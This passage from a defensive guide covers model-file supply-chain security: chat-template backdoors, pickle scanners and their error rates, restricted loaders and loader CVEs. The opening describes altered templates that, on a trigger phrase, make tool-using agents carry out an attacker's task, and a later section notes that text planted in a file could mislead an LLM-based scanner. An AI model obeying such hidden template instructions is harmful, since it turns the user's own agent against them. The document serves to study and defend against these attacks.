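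An altered chat template is more dangerous when the model controls an agent that can use tools, because the harm can then go beyond wrong answers and bad links, which do not run code on the user's machine. On AgentDojo, a test of how well agents resist hidden instructions, the altered template made two models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases, and a third in 19%. Without the trigger phrase, the rate was at most 0.8%. Defences that filter user messages or retrieved documents don't help because the instruction comes from the template. In a second test, a defence that gave the agent extra instructions reduced one model's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer do its normal work.

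Templates have also run code directly. In 2024 a researcher showed that a malicious template could run any program through llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, because the library processed templates without restrictions. The developers fixed this in version 0.2.72. Restricting the template language stops this kind of attack but doesn't stop hidden instructions, which use only the conditions and text that every legitimate template needs.

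### Extracting, reading and replacing a template

Someone can read a template without running it. In a repository for Transformers, it is usually in `chat_template.jinja` or in an entry in `tokenizer_config.json`. In a GGUF file it is in the metadata, and a file can contain more than one, such as a separate template for using tools. This code prints them all with the `gguf` Python package:

```python
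from gguf import GGUFReader

reader = GGUFReader("model.gguf")
for name, field in reader.fields.items():
    if name.startswith("tokenizer.chat_template"):
        print(name)
        print(bytes(field.parts[-1]).decode("utf-8"))
```

The user can then compare the result, line by line, with the template in the original maker's repository. An added condition that would be easy to overlook in the full template stands out in this comparison. The most suspicious addition is a test for particular words in the user's message, followed by new instructions for the model. Web addresses, system commands and unreadable strings of characters also have no obvious purpose in a template.

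*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* provides a tool for this comparison but considers it impractical on a large scale, because many organizations change templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. This is a serious problem for a hub with 180,000 GGUF repositories, while a research group that uses ten models can read the differences itself.

It is often easier to replace the template than to judge it. In Transformers, a user can assign the text of a reviewed file to the tokenizer:

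```python
from pathlib import Path

tokenizer.chat_template = Path("reviewed_template.jinja").read_text()
```

llama.cpp, a widely used program for running GGUF models, accepts a separate file through its `--chat-template-file` option. The replacement should come from the original maker at a pinned revision. If the converter had corrected a bug in the original template, the replacement will bring the bug back, so the user should test the model afterwards, including its use of tools.

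### What surveys of GGUF templates found

In January 2026 Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from over 2,500 accounts. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the software company Splunk, examined their chat templates. GGUF files begin with their metadata, so the survey tool needed only about the first 20 MB of each. Removing duplicates and irrelevant differences left some 1,200 distinct records, and further grouping left roughly 50 templates to inspect. Hodgkinson found nothing malicious. When the template in a file differed from the one in the repository's description, the reason was usually style or a different target program.

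*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* gives much larger numbers for April 2026, with over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories and 3,130 distinct templates. The number of files is very unlikely to have grown eightfold in three months. Hodgkinson's survey probably covered only one or two files in most repositories, while the later count averages ten per repository. A publisher could put a malicious template in only one of a repository's files.

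The difference between 50 and 3,130 templates also matters because a malicious template is likely to be a common one with a few extra lines, and grouping similar templates together could hide those lines. Hodgkinson's result is reasonable evidence that malicious templates were not widespread in January, but weak evidence that there were none. *Canary* has since reported 24 templates that covertly change a model's behaviour, and in November the malspark scan found templates in real attacks.

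At five minutes each, one person could review all 3,130 distinct templates in about 260 hours. A hub could do this once, then check only new templates and show users whether a file contains a known template.

### Reviewing a repository

A team can use the same routine for all the files that accompany the weights.

**List the files.** The hub's programming interface can list everything in a repository at one commit without downloading it:

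```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

commit = "3f9c1e7a5b2d4806c9e1f7a3b5d2084c6e9f1a7b"
for name in HfApi().list_repo_files("example-lab/translator",
                                    revision=commit):
    print(name)
```

Everything except the safetensors files needs either a review or a reason to leave it out.

| Files | What to look for |
|---|---|
| `config.json`, `model_index.json` and other configuration files | An `auto_map` entry, the name of another repository, a value for `trust_remote_code`, unexplained entries that begin with an underscore |
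| Python files | Network connections, commands to the operating system, access to files outside the model's folder, `eval`, long encoded text, further downloads |
| Chat templates | Differences from the original maker's template |
| Other scripts and the model's description | Instructions to run a script or paste a command |

**A built-in architecture is preferable to custom code.** If Transformers includes the architecture, the model should load with `trust_remote_code=False`, and the team can leave all Python files out of its copy of the repository. If it doesn't, a newer release may include it, or another model may do the job without custom code. This is usually the quickest step, since removing code takes less time than reading it.

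**A reviewer should read the code at the pinned revision.** Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files, fewer than three per repository on average, and judged that only about half could run during loading, so a team that loads a few custom models a year can realistically read their code. The reviewer should start with the files named in the configuration and follow every import, including those that lead to another repository. Bandit or Semgrep can help find suspicious lines, but most of their warnings will be harmless, and a file without warnings still needs reading. If the reviewer can't explain what a passage does, the team should not run it on a machine with anything valuable.

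**Keep the reviewed copy.** For a model with a built-in architecture, the team can download only the types of file it needs:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

snapshot_download("example-lab/translator", revision=commit,
    allow_patterns=["*.safetensors", "*.json", "*.jinja",
                    "*.txt", "tokenizer.model"],
    local_dir="reviewed/translator")
```

Programs should then load the model from this folder, with `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` set so that Hugging Face's libraries don't fetch anything else. The team should make the folder read-only for the accounts that run models. Leaving out the Python files also protects against flaws like those in Diffusers, because the folder then contains no code for the library to run.

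When the publisher releases a new revision, the team downloads it to a second folder and compares the two, for example with `diff -r`. Only the changed files need a new review. The team should have a full explanation for any change that adds a Python file, a new `auto_map` entry or a condition in the chat template, even if it has trusted the publisher for years. Programs keep using the old folder until someone has reviewed the new revision.

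## Scanning files before they are loaded

A person can read a repository's Python files and chat template, but a pickle file is binary and may contain thousands of instructions. A scanner reads these instructions without executing them and reports anything that looks dangerous. It may flag a harmless file (a false positive) or miss a malicious one (a false negative).

### How scanners judge a file

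Most pickle scanners find the pickle program inside the model file and list the functions and classes it would import. Hugging Face displays this list next to each pickle file on its hub. Scanners differ in how they use the list to classify the file.

ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist of functions, such as those that run system commands. A file passes if it imports none of them, so the list has to include every dangerous function. Trail of Bits argues in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that this is impossible in practice because the list would have to cover virtually every Python library.

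Fickling, Trail of Bits' scanner, flags every function that isn't on its allowlist. To be listed, a function must not be able to run code, read or change parts of an object, access other Python objects, or start another round of deserialization. Fickling can therefore catch dangerous functions that nobody has thought of, but it also raises false alarms about harmless functions that haven't been added to the list.

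PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two kinds of list. Functions on neither list also lead to a warning.

All these tools check functions by name, but harmless and malicious files can use the same function. Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, could help an attacker reach a dangerous function, but YOLO, a popular family of object-detection models, uses it to rebuild part of the model. A list must either forbid `getattr` and flag YOLO models, or permit it and risk missing an attack.

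Two newer methods try to avoid this problem. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) trained a classifier to recognize malicious files from how often each type of pickle instruction occurs. Qin and colleagues built DITTO, which examines what a file does with each function. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's commercial scanner also looks for harmful use of code in a model file, because such code is not always malicious.

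| Method | What leads to an alert | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | A forbidden function | ModelScan | Misses dangerous functions that nobody has listed |
| Allowlist | Any function without permission | Fickling | Flags harmless functions that nobody has listed |
| Both lists | A forbidden or unknown function | PickleScan | Flags harmless uses of risky functions |
| Learned classifier | A mix of instructions like that of known malicious files | SafePickle | Less reliable on files unlike its training examples |
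| Analysis of use | A function that does something other than rebuild the model | DITTO | Can misjudge the purpose of a step |

### What the labels on Hugging Face mean

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the hub scans every file at each commit. The hub runs PickleScan, the antivirus program ClamAV, and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Since October 2025 it has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), which collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs.

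Antivirus scanning adds little protection against malicious pickle files. Cisco announced that ClamAV can now detect them, although Hugging Face's older documentation says it can't. But when Ohayon and colleagues tested ClamAV 1.5.1 on two collections, it caught only 4% and 27% of the malicious files. They also looked up each file's digest on VirusTotal, which can only recognize a file this way if somebody has already submitted it, and found warnings for about 8% of the malicious files.

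The Hugging Face Hub labels a file with the most severe verdict from any scanner. A file without a label may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If any file is labeled unsafe, the Hub warns about the whole repository. Hugging Face cautions that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains the lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

Qin and colleagues counted the labels on pickle files in popular new repositories. Of 8,859 files with a valid result, 5,840 were labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 pickle files had no valid result, including one from IBM with 2.6 million downloads a month.

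The researchers read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and all 685 unscanned ones, and found nothing malicious. Most of the "unsafe" files were YOLO models that used `getattr`. Every "unsafe" label in this sample was therefore a false alarm, but the sample came from popular repositories, where one would least expect an attack. The researchers did not inspect the files with the other two labels in the same way. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face marks some harmless models as dangerous and leaves some malicious ones unmarked.

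### Judging a function by its use

DITTO analyses a file in four steps:

1. It lets the normal loading library, such as PyTorch, unpack the file and find the pickle program, then takes over before the program runs.
2. It follows the instructions as Python would, but substitutes a placeholder wherever the program would import, call or change something risky.
3. It discards the steps that involve only functions on PyTorch's list of safe ones. On average this reduces 2,995 steps to 404.
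4. It gives the remaining steps to a language model, which judges whether they rebuild a model or do something else.

DITTO reduced the 258 steps in one malicious file to two. The file imported `eval` and used it to run code stored in the file. Rebuilding a model doesn't require this, so DITTO flagged the file.

Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with three other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Each scanner's error rates in the table cover only the files it finished scanning.

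| Scanner | Files finished | False positives | False negatives | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

ModelScan's 8.4% miss rate is close to the 10.7% that Kellas and colleagues found. PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read, but it also raised many false alarms. The extra four seconds DITTO takes hardly matter to a team that downloads a few models a week.

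The choice of files probably favoured DITTO. Of the 959 harmless files, 706 came from the group that Hugging Face had left unscanned or marked "unsafe", and PickleScan flagged 177 of those 706 (25.1%). The 21 "unsafe" files were bound to raise that rate, but PickleScan still flagged about 23% of the others.

DITTO missed none of the 92 malicious files in the test, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, even if future attacks resemble those tested. The result also depends on the language model, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files, all of them obvious demonstrations rather than harmful attacks. Anyone who changes the language model therefore needs to test the scanner again.

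DITTO produced 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of them, the language model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. In the other 13, the steps did not contain enough information to show that the file was harmless. An attacker might also put text in a file to mislead the language model. When Qin and colleagues tried this in one preliminary test, DITTO still flagged the file, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

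Fickling had a 99.5% false-positive rate in the test by Qin and colleagues, but in a test by Trail of Bits it correctly passed 99% of clean files and caught every malicious one. The two tests probably used different allowlists. Qin and colleagues used Fickling's default list, which permits only a few built-in types, while Trail of Bits used a machine-learning list based on 3,000 files from popular Hugging Face repositories. Trail of Bits also made its malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones, so its test doesn't show how well Fickling detects attacks in the wild. Users need to turn on the machine-learning list to get results close to those of Trail of Bits.

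### When a scanner gives no verdict

A scanner that often gives no verdict can be of little use, even if every verdict it does give is correct. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem at eBay in *Beyond F1*. They built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped renamed copies together, which left 145 distinct cases. Seventy were malicious, 65 were harmless, and 10 were deliberately damaged files that had no correct verdict.

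ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave one for only 67 of the 135 cases with a known answer. It failed to finish 48 of the 70 malicious cases. ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, gave a verdict for every case and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling caught 60 malicious cases and did not support the other 10.

How a team handles unfinished scans therefore matters more than the accuracy of finished ones. The next table uses the results from eBay to compare the two possible rules.

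| Scanner and rule | Malicious cases let through, of 70 | Harmless cases refused, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, no verdict counts as a pass | 48 | 0 |
| ModelScan, no verdict counts as a refusal | 0 | 20 |
| Fickling, no verdict counts as a pass | 10 | 50 |
| Fickling, no verdict counts as a refusal | 0 | 65 |
| ModelAudit, always gives a verdict | 0 | 60 |

ModelScan was the best of the three in this test under the stricter rule, but under the looser rule it let through more than two thirds of the attacks, even though its published accuracy would be 100%.

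Running several scanners helped mainly when one of them failed. ModelAudit and Fickling both caught all 48 malicious cases that ModelScan did not finish scanning. But treating a file as malicious whenever any scanner flags it also combines the false alarms from all of them, and in this comparison ModelAudit alone did as well as all three together.

Lan and colleagues made all the files themselves, so the percentages do not predict results on real models. The 50 harmless cases that both ModelAudit and Fickling flagged contained custom objects with features that an attacker could also use. Flagging them is a mistake if a team wants to identify malicious files, but reasonable if it wants to refuse every file that can run code.

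### How much the choice of test files matters

Ohayon and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on 727 labelled pickle files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. On the files held out for testing, it detected 87.5% of the malicious ones and correctly classified 96.9% of the harmless ones as safe. It takes less than a millisecond per file.

The classifier's main reported result is an F1 score of 90.01%, against at most 62.75% for existing scanners. F1 is a single number that falls when a scanner misses attacks or raises false alarms. The comparison is probably unfair, because the 90.01% appears to average the classifier's score for detecting malicious files with its much higher score for recognizing harmless ones, whereas the scores for PickleScan and ClamAV cover malicious files alone. The published rates fit a test in which the classifier caught 14 of 16 malicious files and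 cleared 126 of 130 harmless ones. Those counts give an F1 of about 82% for detecting malicious files, which is still higher than the existing scanners' scores, but by a smaller margin.

The classifier did worse on files that another team had collected for PickleBall, a restricted loader. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but cleared only 60.8% of the harmless ones. PickleScan, an older method, did better on both, catching 97.2% and clearing 92.6%. But the classifier caught all five files in a small set of working malware, while PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four. It seems useful as an additional check, but there is not yet a good case for replacing PickleScan with it.

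The same tests show how much a scanner's results depend on the files. PickleScan flagged about 7% of the harmless files in the PickleBall collection, 28.7% of those in DITTO's test, and all of those Ohayon and colleagues collected themselves. ModelScan flagged every harmless file in both collections that Ohayon and colleagues used, but none of those it gave a verdict on at eBay. Such a large difference suggests the teams also interpreted the tool's output differently.

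A team can estimate how many alerts a scanner will raise by running it on, say, 50 pickle files that the team already uses from publishers it trusts. If the scanner flags 15 of them, the team can expect alerts on roughly 30% of similar files. This test can't measure how many attacks the scanner would miss.

### Malicious files with a "Safe" label

Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners on Hugging Face by uploading files that exploited the Keras and skops flaws they had discovered. Hugging Face gave permission, and the flaws had been public for several weeks. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models that had a layer with harmless Python code, a layer with malicious code, or no such layer.

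| Uploaded file | Malicious? | Label on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Keras model that presents an outside function as a layer | Yes | Unsafe |
| Keras model that misuses Keras's internal functions | Yes | None, because one scan never finished |
| Keras models with malicious code in a layer, two formats | Yes | Unsafe |
| Two skops models | Yes | Safe |
| Pickle file for the flaw in skops's description pages | Yes | Unsafe |
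| Keras models with harmless code in a layer, two formats | No | Unsafe |
| Keras models without code in a layer, two formats | No | Safe |

Hugging Face labeled the malicious skops models "Safe" because no scanner on the hub supported the format. Protect AI's scanner reported "No issue" and JFrog's reported "not a model", and Hugging Face combined these results into the overall "Safe" label. A label like this would mislead the people in the researchers' survey who felt safer on hubs with scanners.

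Taking the most severe verdict helped with the first Keras model, which only Protect AI's scanner detected. But the same rule also produced "Unsafe" labels when scanners wrongly flagged harmless layers. For the `.keras` format, Protect AI's scanner marked the harmless layer as suspicious but found no issue with the malicious one, while JFrog's scanner flagged both layers.

Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate for the hub, but the test does show that a "Safe" label can mean that no scanner could check the file. Hugging Face may have added support for skops since then, but the same problem can arise with any new format. The label also gives little information about attacks outside the weights, such as the AI agent's second model, for which ThreatRoundup reported no warning.

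### Why most alerts are false

When attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an organization scans 10,000 files, one of which is malicious, and its scanner always catches it. The number of false alarms depends on how often the scanner flags the other 9,999. The table uses PickleScan's false-alarm rate on the 706 selected files and DITTO's overall false-alarm rate, and assumes that checking an alert takes a person ten minutes.

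| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1% | About 2,510 | 1 in 2,511 | About 420 hours |
| 0.7% | About 70 | 1 in 71 | About 12 hours |

One person could check the more precise scanner's alerts in two days, but checking the other scanner's would take more than ten weeks, and almost all of the flagged files would be harmless. Reviewers learn to expect false alarms and start approving files without reading the details. If they check only one alert in ten, the malicious file has a 90% chance of getting through despite being flagged.

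The estimate of one malicious file in 10,000 may also be too high. Düzgün's scan, which did not look for pickle attacks, found about one malicious repository in 650,000. At that rate, DITTO would raise roughly 4,600 false alarms for each real attack.

The workload also depends on which labels count as an alert. In the sample of popular repositories, a team that stopped only "unsafe" files would have had to check about 24 in every 10,000. Stopping "caution" files too would have raised that to about 3,400. Stopping only "unsafe" files is manageable, but it lets unfamiliar functions through unchecked.

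A small research group has an easier task than a hub because it may load only a few dozen pickle files a year, which might produce ten alerts at PickleScan's alert rate. Choosing safetensors wherever possible is the best way to reduce that number further, since those files don't need a pickle scan.

### Checking an alert

A reviewer needs to know what the file does with a function, but PickleScan and ModelScan report little more than its name. For a model in PyTorch's ZIP format, these commands extract the pickle program and list its instructions without running them:

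```bash
unzip -p pytorch_model.bin '*/data.pkl' > data.pkl
python -m pickletools data.pkl > instructions.txt
```

The reviewer then searches for the flagged function and follows what happens to it. The examples below come from files that Qin and colleagues examined.

| Flagged function | What the file does with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `getattr` | Fetches the method that runs a YOLO model's detection layer | Harmless |
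| `getattr` | Looks up fixed training settings, such as the type of learning schedule | Harmless |
| `functools.partial` | Prepares standard layers for a weather model with some settings already filled in | Harmless |
| `eval` | Runs a piece of code stored in the file | Malicious |

If the file is harmless, the reviewer should approve only that file, by its digest. Adding `getattr` to the list of permitted functions would silence the alert for all future files, including any that use it in an attack. If the reviewer can't tell what a step is for, the team should refuse the file or look for a safetensors version.

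### Rules for using a scanner

The most important rule is to admit a file only after a tool that supports its format has finished scanning it. A program that admits models automatically should therefore require an explicit pass from the scanner, because the absence of a warning may just mean that the scan failed.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Finished, format supported, no alert | Continue to an isolated load |
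| Alert | Refuse the file until somebody has checked it |
| Waiting, timed out or failed | Refuse, then try again or use another scanner |
| Format not supported | Refuse, or find a version in a supported or safer format |

The team should scan its own copy of the file even if the hub has already scanned it, and record the file's digest with the result. Otherwise, the team may scan one version and load another. The scanner should run in an isolated environment because it opens an untrusted file and may have bugs.

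The team should record the scanner's version and settings, the date, and any list of permitted functions. Lan and colleagues, for example, tested ModelScan 0.8.6, and a later release may give different verdicts on the same files. If researchers discover that a version missed an attack, the team can find every model checked with that version.

A team should rescan the models it still uses whenever it updates its scanner, and scan every new revision of a model before using it. For example, Protect AI added new checks to its scanner after Digregorio and colleagues published their first Keras flaw. A file that had passed before then would need another scan for the new checks to be applied.

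A stranger's pickle file should run only where it can't reach credentials, private data or the network, even if it passes every scan. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners missed most of the evasion methods it tested. Attackers can also try a file against the public scanners before publishing it, so the attacks that reach users are likely to be harder to detect than those in a benchmark.

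## Loading pickle files with a restricted loader

A scanner checks a pickle file before it is loaded, and its results can be wrong. A restricted loader instead checks the file during loading and stops at any function that isn't on its approved list. PyTorch includes such a loader, usually called the weights-only loader. PickleBall, a research system from Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate list for each library so that it can load models the weights-only loader rejects.

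### What the weights-only loader allows

An ordinary pickle loader imports any module named in the file. The weights-only loader looks the name up in a fixed table and imports nothing. According to comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the table contains PyTorch's own types for arrays and numbers, the functions that rebuild arrays from stored bytes, and two of Python's standard containers. The loader also restricts the instructions that change existing objects. BUILD, for example, works only on arrays, model parameters and one type of dictionary.

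A restricted loader's default permissions are enough to load a file of named arrays, the format PyTorch recommends for saving weights. They are not enough for a file that stores a complete model, so the user has to get the model's code separately. Files with NumPy arrays or specialized array types also need extra approval.

The "hello world" pickle from Python's documentation would fail at its first instruction because `os.system`, the function it uses to run a command, is not in the loader's table of allowed functions. PyTorch would then stop with the message "Weights only load failed" and name the function.

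The loader was added in PyTorch 1.13 as an option, `weights_only=True`. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* states that it has been the default since version 2.6. In older versions, users have to turn it on, and the loader itself has a serious flaw.

### How users and libraries switch it off

Several settings affect the restriction:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `weights_only=False` in a call to `torch.load` | Removes the restriction for that load |
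| A `pickle_module` in the call | The restriction is no longer the default |
| `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` in the environment | Removes it from every call that doesn't set `weights_only` |
| `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` in the environment | Applies it to every call, even one with `weights_only=False` |

The library that opens a model can switch the restriction off, so a user may never see the loader refuse a file. The text-processing library flair does this because its models need functions that aren't in PyTorch's table. One flair model that Kellas and colleagues examined had over a million downloads. They had to read both the file and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless.

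The last setting in the table is the best protection against this because it raises an error when a library attempts an unrestricted load. It covers only `torch.load`, so a library that calls Python's pickle module directly can still run any code in the file. To find unsafe calls in its own code, a team can use the check described in Bandit's *B614* or TorchFix, which mikaylagawarecki recommended in *BC-Breaking Change* when announcing the new default to PyTorch's developers.

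Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, has a better solution than flair's. Its *core.safe_globals* documents a function that adds the library's own classes to the approved list, so the restriction can stay on.

### What to do when the loader refuses a file

The error message suggests two fixes, and the first is to set `weights_only=False`. PyTorch's documentation also recommends this for old files that contain a complete model. The message warns that this setting is only for files from a trusted source, but people in a hurry tend to use the first fix that works. There are three better options for files from untrusted sources.

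**Find another format.** A safetensors copy from the same publisher avoids the problem and takes the least work.

**Approve one function after reading its source.** PyTorch can list the unapproved functions and classes in a file without loading it. Suppose a model needs a settings class from a library called `example_lib`, which the team already uses and trusts:

```python
import torch
from torch.serialization import (
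    get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint, safe_globals)

print(get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("model.pt"))
# ['example_lib.config.ModelConfig']

from example_lib.config import ModelConfig

with safe_globals([ModelConfig]):
    weights = torch.load("model.pt", map_location="cpu",
                         weights_only=True)
```

The approval lasts only until the `with` block ends. The alternative, `add_safe_globals`, keeps the approval active for later loads in the same program, including loads of other people's files.

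Approving a function lets the file call it with any arguments, and approving a class lets the file create objects of that class and set their contents. The reviewer therefore has to consider what the function could do with hostile arguments, as well as what it does in this model. A class that stores a few settings is usually fine, but a function that opens files, runs text as code, imports modules by name or calls another function it receives is not. This rules out `getattr`, which many YOLO models use.

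The list may be incomplete because some types are created only during the load. PyTorch gives NumPy's number types as an example. The user may then get a second error and have another type to review.

If no other format exists and the list includes something the reviewer can't approve, the remaining choice is to **load the file without restriction in a sandbox**, with the same precautions as for converting a pickle file.

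If a pickle file needs a long list of functions approved, loading it in a sandbox is usually quicker than reviewing them. A person who approves 30 functions in a row is also unlikely to have read them all carefully.

### Flaws in the loader, and the minimum version

The weights-only loader has had two known flaws that could let a file run code despite the restriction. Ji'an Zhou found the first, CVE-2025-32434. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* notes that the flaw mattered because people set `weights_only=True` in reliance on PyTorch's documentation, which called it safe. The flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 had already fixed it when the details became public in April 2025.

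The second, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a file that corrupts the program's memory during a weights-only load, which could lead to arbitrary code execution. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), which rates the severity 8.8 out of 10, the loader let a file use dictionary instructions on objects that weren't dictionaries and accepted arrays whose stated size was wrong. Version 2.10.0 fixes both flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation three days after publication.

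| PyTorch version | Weights-only loader | Known flaws in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | Optional | Both |
| 2.6.0 to the last release before 2.10.0 | Default | CVE-2026-24747 |
| 2.10.0 and later | Default | None by the end of August 2026 |

The last entry comes from DepScope, a site that collects bug reports for software packages. The minimum version for opening a stranger's pickle file is therefore 2.10.0, but a new installation should use the current release. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) lists that release as 2.15, with 2.16 due before the end of the year.

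Some users have an old version without realizing it. In mid-2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, each packaged in a Debian release, as vulnerable. Patching an old version by hand is difficult. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a developer who couldn't upgrade tried to copy ten changes from version 2.6.0 and got a series of errors. Someone replied that fixing such an old version made little sense and that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models. Those people should upgrade or use another format.

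More memory corruption flaws are likely in PyTorch's weights-only mode. In October 2025, three months before CVE-2026-24747 became public, PyTorch added a warning to its documentation that memory corruption might still be possible in this mode. Memory corruption can also happen after a successful load, for example if the user's code uses indices from the file without checking them and writes outside an array. The mode also doesn't prevent a file from crashing the program or exhausting its memory.

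PyTorch loads `.pt2` files, a newer format for exported models, with a different function, `torch.export.load`. *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026) reported in March that this function can fall back to unrestricted pickle and that users have no setting to prevent it. DepScope still listed the problem as open at the end of August. Until PyTorch confirms a fix, a `.pt2` file from a stranger needs the same precautions as a pickle file loaded without restrictions.

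### How PickleBall makes its lists

The weights-only loader uses the same list of allowed functions for every model unless somebody adds to it. PickleBall generates a list from the source code of the library that made the model. That code defines what the library's models contain, so it also largely determines which functions a harmless file needs.

Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a small library. Its `Model` class has one attribute, `weights`, of the class `Tensor`, whose `__reduce__` method names the function `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall analyses the library as follows:

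1. It starts with `Model`. This class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall permits the file to import `Model` and puts the types of its attributes, here `Tensor`, in a queue. It would also add any subclasses.
2. It takes `Tensor` from the queue and finds the `__reduce__` method. It permits the file to import and call `read_weights_to_tensor`, and queues the types of that function's arguments.
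3. It continues until the queue is empty.

The result is two lists, one of names that a file may import and a much shorter one of functions that it may call. PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module and enforces both lists during the load. A file that tries to call `eval` fails to load because nothing in `Model` needs it.

This analysis is imperfect because Python lets a program attach an object of any type to a model after creating it, and the library's code may not show this. When a file imports something unexpected, PickleBall therefore substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if something later uses the placeholder. For example, 12 flair models contained training records of unlisted types but still worked, because making predictions doesn't require those records.

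Making a list took 9 to 30 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library changes. Enforcing the list added a median of 0.42 milliseconds, or 1.75%, to the time spent reading the pickle. The loads with and without enforcement both used Python's slower version of the pickle module, so the slowdown would be larger relative to the faster version that is normally used. It would still hardly matter, since these loads took only around 24 milliseconds.

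PickleBall's greater drawback is the preparation it requires. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries they tested, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, before their analysis tool could process them. PickleBall's code is public, but a team using it will probably have to do some work for each new library.

### A test on 336 models

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with the weights-only loader and two scanners. They used 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models made with 16 libraries. They made two of the malicious files themselves to get past scanners, and other researchers had found the remaining 82 on Hugging Face.

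| Tool | Malicious files stopped, of 84 | Harmless models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 (100%) |
| Weights-only loader | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

ModelScan missed five files because they used functions that weren't on its denylist, and three because they loaded further content while running. The ninth file it missed would have done no harm in an ordinary load. ModelTracer runs the file and watches for four types of request to the operating system, so it missed attacks that only read or wrote files.

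The perfect scores are good evidence that both loaders stop the attacks people have found on Hugging Face, but weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. The 84 files relied on functions such as `eval`, which no sensible allowlist would include, and none seems designed to defeat a restricted loader.

The loaders' failures on harmless models came from just five of the 16 libraries:

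| Library | Purpose | Models | Weights-only loader | PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | Finding objects in images | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| YOLOv5 | Finding objects in images | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| flair | Text analysis | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | Audio analysis | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS | Speech synthesis | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 | Various | 149 | 149 | 149 |

YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures because their classes are named inconsistently. For instance, PickleBall's list has the full name `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, while the model file uses `models.common.Conv` for the same class. This looks fixable, but somebody would have to check that the shorter name can't lead to a different class. Excluding the YOLO models, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 models (96%) and the weights-only loader loaded 157 (83%).

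The two MeloTTS models that PickleBall refused count in its favour. Both loaded correctly, but generating speech opened a second pickle file, which called a function that wasn't on PickleBall's list of allowed functions. Kellas and colleagues tested only whether the weights-only loader could load the models, so they counted these two as successes without testing it on the second file.

PickleBall offers no compatibility advantage for the 11 libraries in the last row. It is most useful to flair and PyAnnote users. YOLO users will usually need another format or a sandbox, whichever loader they use.

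### How often the weights-only loader refuses a model

The weights-only loader refused 95 of the 252 harmless models (37.7%). In a separate survey, Kellas and colleagues found a much lower rate among popular repositories. They took the 1,500 most downloaded of 4,553 repositories that offered only pickle weights, and could examine 1,426. Of these, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model the loader would refuse.

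The difference comes mainly from how Kellas and colleagues chose the test models. They deliberately looked for libraries that define their own types of model, since PickleBall is meant for those. The loader refused every model from flair, PyAnnote and the two YOLO libraries, and accepted every model from the other 12 libraries, so the 37.7% refusal rate is the share of the test models that came from those four.

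The survey is the better guide to what a typical user will encounter. It overstates failures by counting a repository if any model file in it would fail, even one the user might not need. It can also miss failures because it examined the files without loading them, and some types appear only during a load. The figures are from March 2025, and PyTorch may have extended its list since then.

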